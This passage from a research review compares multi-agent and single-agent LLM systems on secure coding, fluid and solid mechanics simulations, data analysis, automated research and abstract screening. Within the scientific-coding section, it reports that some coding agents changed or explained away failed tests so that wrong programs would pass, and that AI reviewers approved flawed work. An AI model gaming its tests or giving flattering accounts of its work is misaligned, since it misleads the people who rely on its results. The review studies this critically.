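A program can meet every listed requirement and still be easy to attack. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in seven frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen, one other team and three single agents. All ran on GPT-4o-mini. In each of the 150 tasks, the framework had to either write a secure version of some unsafe Python code or repair a known weakness in a real open-source project. When code passed the ordinary checks, security tools scanned it, and a researcher reviewed everything they flagged.

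The seven frameworks produced 1,030 usable results, of which 170 passed the ordinary checks but were insecure. In about half of these, the agent left out a necessary protection, often by tidying the code around a dangerous command but keeping the command. In 21%, it added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the other 31%, it created a new weakness.

The four teams averaged about 29 such failures each and the three single agents about 18. These averages are hard to compare because code that fails the ordinary checks can't count as a hidden failure, and because the researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular faults. The kinds of failure are more informative. New weaknesses made up 36% of the teams' failures and 20% of the single agents'. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the extra configuration files and other supporting material that teams generate.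 In 27 cases the new weakness began in the design stage, and all 27 came from MetaGPT or ChatDev.

Most of the teams had a reviewer, but it rarely caught the problem. In one task, the program had to open a file chosen by the user. The planner did not specify that users should only be able to reach files in one folder, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it had all the requested functions.

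A reviewer might do better with more specific instructions. In AutoGen's own test, adding an agent whose only job was to look for unsafe code improved detection. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that leading coding agents, when asked to review or explain their work, often recognised the weaknesses they had just introduced. But agents on the same base model may miss the same weaknesses. On four of the tasks in Bai and colleagues' study, six of the seven frameworks left the same type of weakness, though the shared prompts and tasks could also explain that.

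Agents also copy security weaknesses from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities* gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code. It used 96 tasks on server software and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both sets, agents repeated the weaknesses, and warnings in the prompt reduced the problem but did not prevent it.

There is little evidence about how well the 2023 teams work on existing software. In late 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev both gained features for changing existing projects, but the tasks in rSDE-Bench, E2EDev, *TraceDev* and ARC's benchmarks all involve writing a new program. The 65 repair tasks in Bai and colleagues come closest to testing this work, but each involves only a single file.

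### Is the code easy to maintain?

Nobody seems to have measured how easily a programmer could maintain the code MetaGPT or ChatDev writes. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that most earlier work on generating whole projects produced fairly small programs from simple descriptions, so maintenance problems were unlikely to appear.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code in general, describes a comparison of Java code from four AI models with professional solutions. All four models' code had more "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as duplicated code, and the gap grew on more complex tasks. Another study in the review found no direct link between models' pass@1 scores and the number of problems in the code that passed, so a high test score is poor evidence of tidy code. However, *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*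 (2026) notes that studies usually infer maintainability from signs like code smells and don't measure how much work the code causes later.

### What single coding agents do now

A modern coding agent does much of the work that the 2023 teams divided among several roles. It reads the project, plans a change, edits files, runs the tests and tries again, keeping a single continuous history throughout. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in GitHub projects, a coding agent called Trae had scored nearly 80% by the time Kong and colleagues wrote. Every SWE-bench task involves an existing codebase, and MetaGPT and ChatDev have hardly been tested on that kind of work.

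Building a large program from scratch is harder. Fewer than half of the tested features worked on the six websites built by Cursor (48%) and Copilot (44%), although both agents ran on a model that is now a year old and stronger ones have replaced it. Both also stopped early, using a fraction of ARC's tokens even though the researchers had set no limit. Newer benchmarks such as *ProjDevBench* (2026) and *E2E-SWE* (2026) focus on this kind of task, in which an agent or model must produce a whole working codebase from a description.

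## How well do agent teams write scientific and simulation code?

Agent teams can usually produce a simulation that runs, at least when the task resembles an example they can copy. Getting the physics right is harder, and most of their built-in checks don't test for it. A program can run to the end, and even solve its equations perfectly, while simulating the wrong object or using the wrong equations for the right one.

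### MetaOpenFOAM: an assembly line for fluid dynamics

OpenFOAM is a free program for simulating how liquids and gases flow. Each simulation, called a case, is a folder of text files that describe the fluid, the boundary conditions, the solver settings and the mesh, the grid of cells that fills the space. The files depend on one another, and one wrong keyword can stop the run.

*MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses MetaGPT to build a team that writes OpenFOAM input files from a one-sentence request. An Architect searches a database of OpenFOAM's tutorials for a similar case and lists the files needed. An InputWriter writes each file using the matching tutorial file as a guide, and a Runner starts the simulation. If OpenFOAM reports an error, a Reviewer identifies which files caused it and the InputWriter rewrites them. The team can repeat this loop up to 20 times.

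The test had eight cases, each run ten times with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues graded the runs from 0 to 4 and, confusingly, also called this grade executability. A run got a 3 if it reached its end time and a 4 if a person confirmed that it also met every requirement in the request. Only a 4 counted as a pass. 85% of runs passed, and the average cost was $0.22 per run. Four of the cases passed in all ten runs, while a simulation of air circulating in a heated cavity passed in only four.

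This is a stricter standard than whether the code runs, but the tasks were easy because all eight were variations on OpenFOAM's tutorials. The team mostly had to find the right tutorial and change a few settings. It couldn't set up a flow from its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, because that requires a calculation first. One case, a liquid flowing round a square bend, passed every run when the user requested 100 steps but failed every run at 1,000 because the longer calculation didn't converge. The short runs probably stopped before the problem appeared.

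The Reviewer starts work only when OpenFOAM reports an error, so it can't catch a simulation that runs without errors but models the wrong object. Chen and colleagues removed the tutorials and asked the agents to simulate PitzDaily, a standard test in which fluid flows over a step in a channel. The agents replaced the channel with a plain cube of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. The simulation still reached its end time without an error message, so the Reviewer was never called.

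### Foam-Agent and the larger test

*Foam-Agent* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) compares a team of the same name with MetaOpenFOAM on 110 cases. Foam-Agent has similar roles, plus one agent for meshes and another for plots. It doesn't descend from MetaGPT but runs on LangGraph (*SwarmFoam*, 2026), a toolkit that arranges an agent system's steps as a graph. Its Input Writer works in a fixed order, so that when it writes the boundary conditions, it can consult the fluid properties it has already written.

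| Share of 110 cases that ran | Foam-Agent | MetaOpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 17.3% |

With GPT-4o, MetaOpenFOAM scored 85% on its own eight cases but 17.3% on this benchmark, even though the benchmark's cases only had to run. The eight cases were evidently a poor guide to its performance on a wider range. Several of Foam-Agent's creators helped build the benchmark, so it may favor Foam-Agent.

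The table does not measure whether the physics is correct. For three of the cases, Yue and colleagues compared the results with an expert's simulation. Foam-Agent's pictures matched well. MetaOpenFOAM's showed flow that was much too slow in one case and a domain with the wrong shape in another, even though it produced a flow field in both. Yue and colleagues leave it to future work to check the results as well as whether the case runs.

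### Reviewers, error messages and examples

Researchers tested MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent with parts of each agent team removed to see which parts mattered. The MetaOpenFOAM figures below are for runs that met the request, while the Foam-Agent figures, obtained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are for runs that finished.

| Part removed | Without it | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM: tutorials | 0% | 85% |
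| MetaOpenFOAM: Reviewer | 27.5% | 85% |
| MetaOpenFOAM: Reviewer's check for missing files | 70% | 85% |
| Foam-Agent: Reviewer | 57.3% | 88.2% |
| Foam-Agent: separate indexes for searching the tutorials | 84.6% | 88.2% |

The Reviewer looks very valuable in both systems, but removing it also removes every chance to try again, so the comparison is between one attempt and many. Chen and colleagues describe the Reviewer as the component that separates real collaboration from "a simple aggregation of single agents", but their result can't establish this. Neither group tried the obvious control, which is to send OpenFOAM's error message straight back to the agent that wrote the files. Writing the files in the right order mattered much less once Foam-Agent had a Reviewer, because the repair loop later fixed the mistakes that the right order would have prevented.

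A single agent can run that loop. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, gave a general-purpose coding agent nine OpenFOAM tasks similar to existing tutorials. With its ordinary instructions, the agent ran the solver and used the logs to fix errors, but only four of the nine simulations reached their end time. The researchers then told it to copy the most similar tutorial, change as little as possible and work from the first error in the log. All nine simulations finished, and the agent used fewer tokens.

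The study ran each task only once and did not test a team on the same tasks. Still, changing the prompt gave one agent most of what the specialised teams were designed to provide. This also fits MetaOpenFOAM's result of 0% without its tutorials. For this kind of work, having a good example to copy seems to matter more than the number of agents.

Xiao and colleagues report a small error relative to the reference solution in only seven of the nine finished runs. The agent had more trouble when it couldn't copy a mesh. On four tasks with an obstacle in the flow, the agent using MiniMax-M2.1 left the obstacle out of two meshes and put it in the wrong place in a third. With GPT-5.2, it completed all four simulations, so a better model solved the problem without a specialised meshing agent.

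### A copper plate, step by step

The best-known team in solid mechanics is *MechAgents*, which Ni and Buehler (2023) built with AutoGen and GPT-4. Its agents write finite element programs, which divide an object into small pieces and solve the equations for all of them together. Ni and Buehler compared AutoGen's basic pair of assistant and user proxy, in effect a single agent, with a group chat of a planner, a scientist, an engineer, a code executor and a critic.

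The agents' hardest task is to calculate how a copper plate deforms when its left edge is fixed and its right edge is pulled 2 centimetres outwards. The plate is one metre square, with a round hole in the middle. The agents also have to calculate the total force on the right edge.

The pair of agents produced a script that ran and reported a force of 0.0. The assistant called this "expected" because the plate's top and bottom edges were free to move. Stretching a copper plate takes force, so zero can't be right. The script also left out the hole in the plate and the properties of copper, and it used the wrong equation.

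The group chat went better:

1. The planner proposed a plan. After comments from the critic, it added the equation for an elastic solid.
2. The engineer wrote a script without copper's stiffness. Python reported the missing values and the engineer supplied them.
3. The critic noticed that the hole was missing, and the engineer added it.
4. The new script ran and also printed a force of 0.0. The critic said that this "seems incorrect" and suggested checking the stress formula and the force calculation.
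5. The engineer found that the program was adding up the force along an edge that it had never labelled, and corrected this.
6. The script printed about 2.05 billion newtons. The critic called the result reasonable and approved it.

Step 4 is good evidence that a reviewer can catch a mistake that produces no error message. Ni and Buehler count the final answer as correct, and it is about what the equation for an elastic solid should give. But copper doesn't behave elastically when stretched this far. In a two-dimensional calculation the force is per metre of thickness, so the average stress is about 2 gigapascals, while even hard-drawn copper breaks at roughly 0.4 gigapascals. A real plate would deform permanently and carry a much smaller force. The request named the material and left the choice of theory to the agents, so choosing a suitable one was part of the job. The critic checked the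 answer against the equation but did not check whether the equation applied. It also approved newtons as the unit, when it should have been newtons per metre.

This was also a single conversation for each team. *MechAgents* is a set of case studies and gives no success rates or costs.

### Reviewers that agree with each other

In *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Tian and Zhang (2024) repeated four simpler tasks from *MechAgents* using a later version of AutoGen with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model even then. Seven combinations of roles attempted each task 40 times, for 1,120 runs in all, with 12 turns of conversation per run. The roles were a Coder, an Executor that runs the code, a Critic, a second identical Critic, and a Rebuttal agent meant to disagree with the Critic.

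The second task was to push the right edge of a plate sideways and calculate how the plate deforms. With just a Coder and an Executor, all 40 programs ran, but none did what the task asked. Adding a Critic produced 6 correct results, adding both a Critic and a Rebuttal agent produced 10, and using two Critics produced 4. So reviewers helped a little, although running the code alone had not. Tian and Zhang conclude that redundant reviewers reduce success, but the difference between 6 and 4 correct results in 40 runs could easily be chance.

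In all 36 failures of the team with two Critics, the program ran but applied the wrong boundary conditions at the plate's edges. In a typical exchange, the Executor reported that the code worked and both Critics said it looked good. The second Critic used the same model and prompt as the first, so its approval added no new check.

The reviewers could also make the code worse. In 14 failed runs of the easiest task, the Critic spoke 52 times, and 16 of its comments reported a fault in a program that had been correct from the start. Since these runs failed, the team must have broken a working program. The Rebuttal agent endorsed 14 of the 16 mistaken comments. Tian and Zhang compare this to groupthink in human teams, but part of the cause may be the prompt's instructions to think differently from the Critic and also to reach "a common solution" with it. The Rebuttal agent did better when it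 had an error report to work from than when it had another agent's opinion. On the second task, all five of its substantive suggestions came just after the Executor had reported an error.

The last two tasks added a hole and then asked for a map of the shear stress. Only the team of Coder, Executor and Critic ever produced pictures that matched the reference, in two runs of each task. Those programs had the wrong formula for stress. For a thin plate with stiffness $E$ and Poisson's ratio $\nu$, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched, the stress $\sigma$ depends on the strain $\varepsilon$ like this:

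$$\sigma = \frac{E}{1+\nu}\,\varepsilon + \frac{E\nu}{1-\nu^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)\,I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)$ is the sum of the stretches in the two directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. The agents had written

$$\sigma = \frac{2E\nu}{1-\nu^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{E}{1+\nu}\,\mathrm{tr}(\varepsilon)\,I$$

They had swapped the two coefficients and doubled one of them. With the task's value of $\nu = 0.3$, the calculated stress is 14% too low for a given shear strain and 30% too high for a stretch in one direction. An error of this size may not change the look of a coloured map much. No reviewer in any team noticed it, and by Tian and Zhang's check no team got the physics right on either task. Their abstract nonetheless credits the three-agent team with "physically and visually correct solutions".

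### A tester that can't see the code

Current models are far better at this work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) set 17 harder finite element tasks and compared each program's output with a trusted reference program's, so code that ran but gave the wrong output got no credit. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 87.1% of its attempts without running any code.

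A researcher who uses such a program often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so Hamdi and colleagues also estimated how often three attempts would all be right. If $c$ of a task's five attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{Pass}^3 = \frac{\binom{c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}$$

If a model succeeds in three of five attempts, any three of those attempts must include a success, but its Pass³ is only 10%.

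Letting a single agent run and revise its code helped more often than it hurt. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, a simple agent of this kind did better than a single response on 41 and worse on 12. Claude Opus 5's Pass³ rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, at about 45 cents per run.

Most of the remaining failures involved inadequate tests written by the agents themselves. Hamdi and colleagues collected 249 wrong programs that single-agent tools had submitted as finished, and had language models label what went wrong. The labels are approximate, since the first three judges disagreed about 145 of the programs. In 73% of cases, the tests left out relevant situations. For example, one agent tested its solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program. In 12%, the agent explained away a failed test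 or changed it to fit the wrong answer.

These results led Hamdi and colleagues to try two agents, a coder and a tester. The tester reads the task and works out the expected answers itself. It can run the coder's program but can't read it, so it is less likely to copy the coder's assumptions. It keeps its tests from one version of the program to the next, and only the tester can submit the program.

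In one run, the coder's first program for a rubber-like material agreed almost exactly with a known solution. The tester tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. The coder corrected one formula, which left four failures. The tester then moved every point on the boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with them, but one didn't, and the coder traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests the tester had written by then, as well as the independent evaluation.

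Each setup in this table had 85 attempts:

| Setup | Correct programs | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 70 | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 74 | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 | 84.7% |

The pair with Astra as coder had the highest scores in the study and cost about 77 cents per run. This is the best evidence so far that a second agent can improve scientific code, but the study lacked an important control, in which Astra or Fable worked alone with permission to run its code. Part of the gain may therefore come from running the code and not from the tester. With Fable as coder, the pair produced just one more correct program than Fable had in a single response, although its results were more consistent across attempts at the same task. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend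 repeating it against a single agent with the same computing budget.

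## How well do agent teams analyse data and carry out research?

Agent teams can now take a dataset or a research goal and return a finished analysis, a better model or a draft paper. How much the team itself contributes is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from demonstrations that a system produced a good result. A controlled comparison gives the same task to a team and to another arrangement, such as a single agent, and changes as little else as possible. The few that exist favour teams in long searches, where agents run dozens of experiments to improve a score. In screening papers for medical reviews, however, averaging the answers of separate models worked about as well as discussion or better, and cost much less.

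### Data Interpreter: a plan instead of a company

MetaGPT's developers dropped its software-company roles, such as Product Manager and Architect, when they built Data Interpreter for data science. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) call it "an LLM agent" in *Data Interpreter*, and it would probably count as a single agent under the stricter definition.

Data Interpreter first draws up a graph of tasks. For predicting a machine's condition, the graph might include exploring the data, finding outliers, training a model and evaluating it. An arrow from one task to another means that the second needs the first one's output. This lets the language model work on a task with only the relevant earlier results instead of the whole history. Data Interpreter writes and runs code for one task at a time. If the code fails, it reads the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the task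 still fails, it revises the plan, keeps the finished tasks that the new plan shares with the old one, and continues.

A task normally counts as a success when its code runs. An ordinary fit to the physics student's spring measurements would therefore pass.

Hong and colleagues tested the system on InfiAgent-DABench, a set of 257 questions about 52 data files:

| Correct answers | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | GPT-4o |
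|---|---|---|
| Model called directly | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| AutoGen | 71.5% | not tested |
| Data Interpreter | 73.6% | 94.9% |

With GPT-4, both frameworks did worse than the model called directly. Hong and colleagues explain that the growing history overflowed GPT-4's context window and made tasks fail. With GPT-4o, which has a larger window, the same design gained 19 points. Hong and colleagues didn't run AutoGen on GPT-4o, so the 94.9% doesn't show an advantage over AutoGen.

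On a set of Kaggle prediction problems, Data Interpreter averaged 0.95 on its developers' own composite scale, against 0.86 for AutoGen and 0.88 for OpenDevin, a coding agent platform. All three used the same version of GPT-4. Data Interpreter cost $0.84 and OpenDevin cost $3.01. Data Interpreter's lead over AutoGen was much larger on 20 open-ended tasks (0.97 against 0.46), partly because the other frameworks couldn't log in to an email account.

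Planning appears to help a great deal. In an ablation on four of the prediction problems, adding the revisable plan to a basic loop of writing and running code raised the average score by 0.48, to 0.85. Letting the model build ready-made tools into its code raised it further, to 0.94. The basic loop also used simplified prompts, so the plan may not account for all of the first gain. Both gains came from organising the work better within what is close to a single agent.

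### cmbagent and Denario: from a question to a paper

Systems descended from AutoGen still use many agents. *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) introduced cmbagent, which has about 30 agents and runs on AG2. The system does cosmology and other quantitative research without human help. Chi Wang, one of AutoGen's creators, co-wrote the paper.

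A run has two phases. In the planning phase, a planner divides the task into steps and assigns an agent to each, and a reviewer criticises the plan. They repeat this for as many rounds as the user sets. In the control phase, a controller gives each step to a researcher, which reasons and summarises, or to an engineer, which writes code. A formatting agent tidies the code, an executor runs it, and an interpreter reads the output and decides which agent acts next. If a Python package is missing, the interpreter calls an installer. The session ends after too many failed runs.

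After every step, cmbagent deletes its agents' conversations and keeps only the final code, its output and the researcher's messages, which roughly halves the cost. This resembles ChatDev's long-term memory, although cmbagent keeps more of the evidence.

Xu and colleagues report three tests, and they support different conclusions:

- **Cosmology software.** The team's specialist in CAMB, a standard package for cosmological calculations, attempted 14 problems ten times each. On three of them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, while the specialist did much better. The specialist also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the package's documentation in its prompt. This is a fairly well-controlled test of documentation, which a single agent could read too.
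- **Short data problems.** On part of DS-1000, a benchmark of questions about common Python libraries, planning and control raised the success rate from 66% to 78% over a simpler "one shot" mode. The planned version makes more model calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.
- **A supernova analysis.** cmbagent estimated cosmological parameters from a catalogue of exploding stars and succeeded on its first run. This is a demonstration. The catalogue dates from 2012, and the model had probably seen published analyses of it.

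As with Data Interpreter, the main automatic check is whether the code runs. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025) describes a later version that also checks the plots. GPT-4o turns the scientific request into a list of things a correct plot should show, and a model that can read images inspects the plot. For the spring program, the list might include error bars, and their absence could reveal that the program had ignored the third column.

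Denario extends the process to producing a whole paper. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues built it with AG2 and LangGraph (*The Denario project*, 2025). All of its AG2 agents belong to cmbagent. An "idea maker" proposes projects and an "idea hater" criticises them. A researcher agent then writes a method, cmbagent carries out the analysis, and a separate group of LangGraph agents writes up the results as a manuscript. Another agent searches the literature and adds references.

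The Denario project presents 13 AI-generated papers, on subjects from the asteroid belt to cognitive decline in fruit bats. Experts in each field scored the papers and commented on them as peer reviewers would. These papers are demonstrations too, because a score for a finished paper doesn't show which agents improved it. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues also chose the language models by trial and error instead of comparing them systematically. They recommend Denario for exploring many possibilities "at a more superficial level", with researchers following up the promising ones.

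### Results that others could check

Results confirmed in a laboratory are more convincing than a well-written paper, which can still be wrong. The best-known example is the Virtual Lab (Swanson et al., *Nature*, 2025), whose agents designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the coronavirus.

Human researchers chose this goal, set the agendas for the agents' meetings and gave high-level feedback. An agent acting as principal investigator led several specialists and a critic. The agents decided to modify existing nanobodies and chose the software: ESM to suggest mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how the proteins would fit together, and Rosetta to estimate how strongly they would bind. This produced 92 designs, which human scientists tested. Two bound better to the recent JN.1 or KP.3 variants while still binding strongly to the original virus's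 spike protein. The experiments confirmed binding, an early step towards a treatment.

A binding test can show whether a design binds to its target. To find out whether the team was needed to produce it, researchers would also have to give the same problem to a single agent with the same model, tools and human guidance.

### AutoScientists: a team without a central planner

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) made that kind of comparison in *AutoScientists*. Their system normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments and six experiment agents run them. No agent assigns work to the rest. All of them read from and write to a shared record containing the best program so far, the result of every experiment, a discussion forum and lists of dead ends.

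At the start, the agents post research directions and criticise each other's proposals. When a majority vote to stop, an analyst chosen by an alphabetical rule writes down the resulting teams. Each team then works through its own queue of experiments. If progress stalls, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or close teams.

Because all the agents build on the same best program, one lucky result could mislead everyone. The system therefore estimates $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs with different random seeds. If $\Delta$ is the improvement over the current best, the rule is:

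$$\begin{cases} \Delta > 2\sigma & \text{accept} \\ 0 < \Delta \le 2\sigma & \text{run again, accept only if both runs improve} \\ \Delta \le 0 & \text{reject} \end{cases}$$

The main baseline was Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's single-agent loop, which changes a program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. Autoresearch and the team used the same base model and the same amount of computing for experiments. The team used more tokens, though within the same order of magnitude.

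#### Training a small language model

In the first task, each experiment trained a small language model for five minutes. The score was bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, and Autoresearch reached the same score after 65.

The difference in final scores was tiny, however. After 50 experiments, the team had 0.9777 and Autoresearch had 0.9790. The gap of 0.0013 is within the $2\sigma$ band for this task, about 0.0015, so the team's own rule would have required a second run. In longer runs, Autoresearch reached 0.9773 and the team stayed at 0.9777. The team may find good changes sooner, but this test doesn't show that it ends up with a better program.

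A second test gives stronger evidence. Both systems started from the team's best program and had the same list of dead ends. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while Autoresearch found none in 100. Autoresearch never proposed the first change that helped the team. However, each system ran only once, and the starting program was the team's own.

#### Predicting the effects of mutations

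The best-controlled result comes from protein research. Both systems tried to improve Kermut, a method that predicts how mutations change a protein's behaviour. They used data on how strongly the coronavirus's spike protein binds to its human receptor. The score was Spearman's correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the mutations with the measured one.

Kermut scored 0.747. Over three runs each, with the same number of experiments, Autoresearch averaged 0.809 and the team averaged 0.838. The team's worst run beat Autoresearch's best, but Autoresearch, which uses a single agent, still achieved about two-thirds of the team's improvement over Kermut.

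Gao and colleagues then applied the team's best method, unchanged, to all 217 datasets in the ProteinGym benchmark. The average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700, so the method wasn't just tuned to one dataset. Although the ranking improved, the mean squared error rose slightly, so the predicted values were no more accurate.

#### Biomedical prediction tasks

On BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average at the 74th percentile of public human entries, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch. More than four-fifths of the team's lead came from the nine drug-discovery tasks. The two systems tied on protein engineering and were close on single-cell data.

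Percentiles can exaggerate small differences. One drug-discovery task involves predicting which compounds block hERG, a channel in the heart. Answers are scored by AUROC, the chance that a random blocker ranks above a random non-blocker. A score of 0.867 was at the 86th percentile, while 0.843 was only at the 43rd. AutoScientists' three runs on this task scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862, so luck could change its percentile a lot. Most of the other tasks had only one run.

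#### How many agents?

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the team on three tasks:

| | Autoresearch | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG (higher is better) | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Spike binding, no starting method (higher is better) | 0.593 | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9790 | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

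Teams of fourteen agents never did best, and on two of the tasks they did worse than a single agent. For spike binding, one analyst and one experimenter did best by a wide margin. Most of these figures come from single runs, but they provide little evidence that bigger teams are generally better.

The value of communication also varied by task. When Gao and colleagues cut the agents off from each other's results and comments, the score on a task about signals between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435. On the hERG task, the isolated agents scored 0.853, the same as the average of the full team's three runs.

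### Separate workers or shared code?

AutoScientists has both parallel experiments and discussion. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, which *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes as the most direct test of these designs. Their task was also to improve a small language model's training program, this time on a single consumer graphics card. They compared three arrangements:

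- A single agent proposes one change per round and tests it.
- Three subagents each propose and test a change in their own copy of the code. If at least two changes help, a coordinator tries to combine them.
- A team of three experts, in architecture, optimisation and efficiency, takes turns editing one shared copy. After six turns, the system tests the result. If the program crashes, an engineer agent tries to repair it.

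With 300 seconds for each training job, the subagents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the expert team made three. The single agent improved early and then stalled. The subagents had the lowest crash rate. The experts' edits to the same file often conflicted, with missing imports or incompatible array sizes.

The separate subagents got better results than the single agent, but they could also run more training jobs. The limit of 300 seconds (600 in a second experiment) applied to each job rather than each round, so the subagents could run up to four jobs in a round, or 200 over 50 rounds, while the single agent could run only 50. The coordinator and the repair engineer also used GLM-4.7, a newer model than the single agent's GLM-4.6V. A fairer baseline would have given the single agent as many training jobs as the subagents.

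Shen and colleagues argue from a handful of examples that expert teams have more potential for complex changes. The subagents kept shrinking the same part of the network, from four times its base width to 0.75 times, while the experts changed the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the embeddings together. The experts' edits were more varied but produced fewer improvements, and the paper's experiments don't show the team overtaking the subagents on a harder task.

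### Screening papers for a medical review

To start a systematic review, researchers screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. The task suits a controlled test because human reviewers have already labelled the answers. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) used 28 reviews with 66,622 abstracts. Three inexpensive models from 2024 judged whether each abstract met each of the review's criteria, and the system ranked the abstracts by score.

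The researchers combined the models in three ways. The simplest was to average their scores without letting the models communicate. In a debate, each model saw the others' answers and could change its own. In adjudication, a stronger model graded the three answers, and the system weighted them accordingly.

One measure of success is the work saved if a person reads down the ranking until they have found 95% of the relevant papers:

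$$\text{WSS@95\%} = \frac{\text{abstracts left unread}}{\text{all abstracts}} - 0.05$$

The subtraction removes the 5% that a reader would save, on average, with a random order.

| | Work saved, treatment reviews | Work saved, diagnostic reviews | Model cost, all 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 0.481 | 0.529 | $13 |
| Average of three models | 0.606 | 0.680 | $111 |
| Debate, then average | 0.589 | 0.579 | $526 |
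| Adjudicator's grades | 0.525 | 0.593 | $1,613 |

Averaging saved the most work and cost far less than debate or adjudication. On the diagnostic reviews, adjudication scored slightly higher on mean average precision (0.345 against 0.341), which measures how close to the top relevant papers are ranked.

Debate helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, the most, raising its average precision on the treatment reviews from 0.290 to 0.419. But the models' answers also became more alike, which left less to gain from averaging them. Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute the success of averaging to the models making different mistakes. Two different models were enough to get much of the benefit.

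The savings are theoretical, since a reviewer who doesn't already know the answers can't tell when they have found 95% of the relevant papers. The models are also old. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a newer multi-agent system beat a single prompt on epidemiology reviews with all three models they tried, with F1 scores of up to 0.776 for screening. However, a single prompt is a weaker baseline than an average of several independent answers.

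### Can games predict which models work well together?

Some models may simply be better teammates than others. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this idea with 41 open-weight models and six games from behavioural economics. In the Weakest-Link game, ten players each choose an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 10, and player $i$ receives

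$$u_i = 2\min_j e_j - e_i$$

If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, but if one player chooses 0, the others lose the effort they put in. In another game, O-Ring, players draw on a shared pool to improve their own work. One poor contribution can ruin the group's output, but taking too much drains the pool.

The same models then worked on four scientific tasks with artificial data and known answers, such as detecting a sudden change in an ecosystem. Four small teams worked in sequence and shared one budget. A language model graded their reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The study covers 17,388 runs.

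Models that took more from the pool in O-Ring wrote reports that were worse on accuracy, completeness and quality, even after the researchers controlled for model size and benchmark scores. In Weakest-Link, models that put in more effort wrote more accurate reports, but these were less complete and had lower quality scores. The Weakest-Link result fits poorly with the abstract's claim that models that cooperate well do better on all three measures.

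The statistical evidence is also limited because the game scores differ only between models, so the thousands of runs provide just 41 independent cases for testing their effects. Scores on two versions of a resource-sharing game have large, opposite estimated effects on report quality, +0.65 and −0.52 per standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. Such estimates often appear when two predictors are too closely related for the analysis to separate their effects.

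Kumar and colleagues claim a predictive association, not a causal one. The games could still be a quick way to choose a model for a team, since all six take about 1.5 minutes, while one scientific run takes about ten. The study has no single-agent condition, but it does test larger teams. Adding a third agent to each team of two raised accuracy by 0.008 and lowered completeness by 0.046.

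## In what ways do the teams fail?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley. It presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes, which are defined, recurring ways in which a run goes wrong. The October 2025 version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. Most of the faults are mundane, such as repeating steps, overlooking part of the request, not noticing that the task is finished, or approving work without checking it properly. Only about a tenth of the faults need more than one agent to occur.

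### How the researchers built the list

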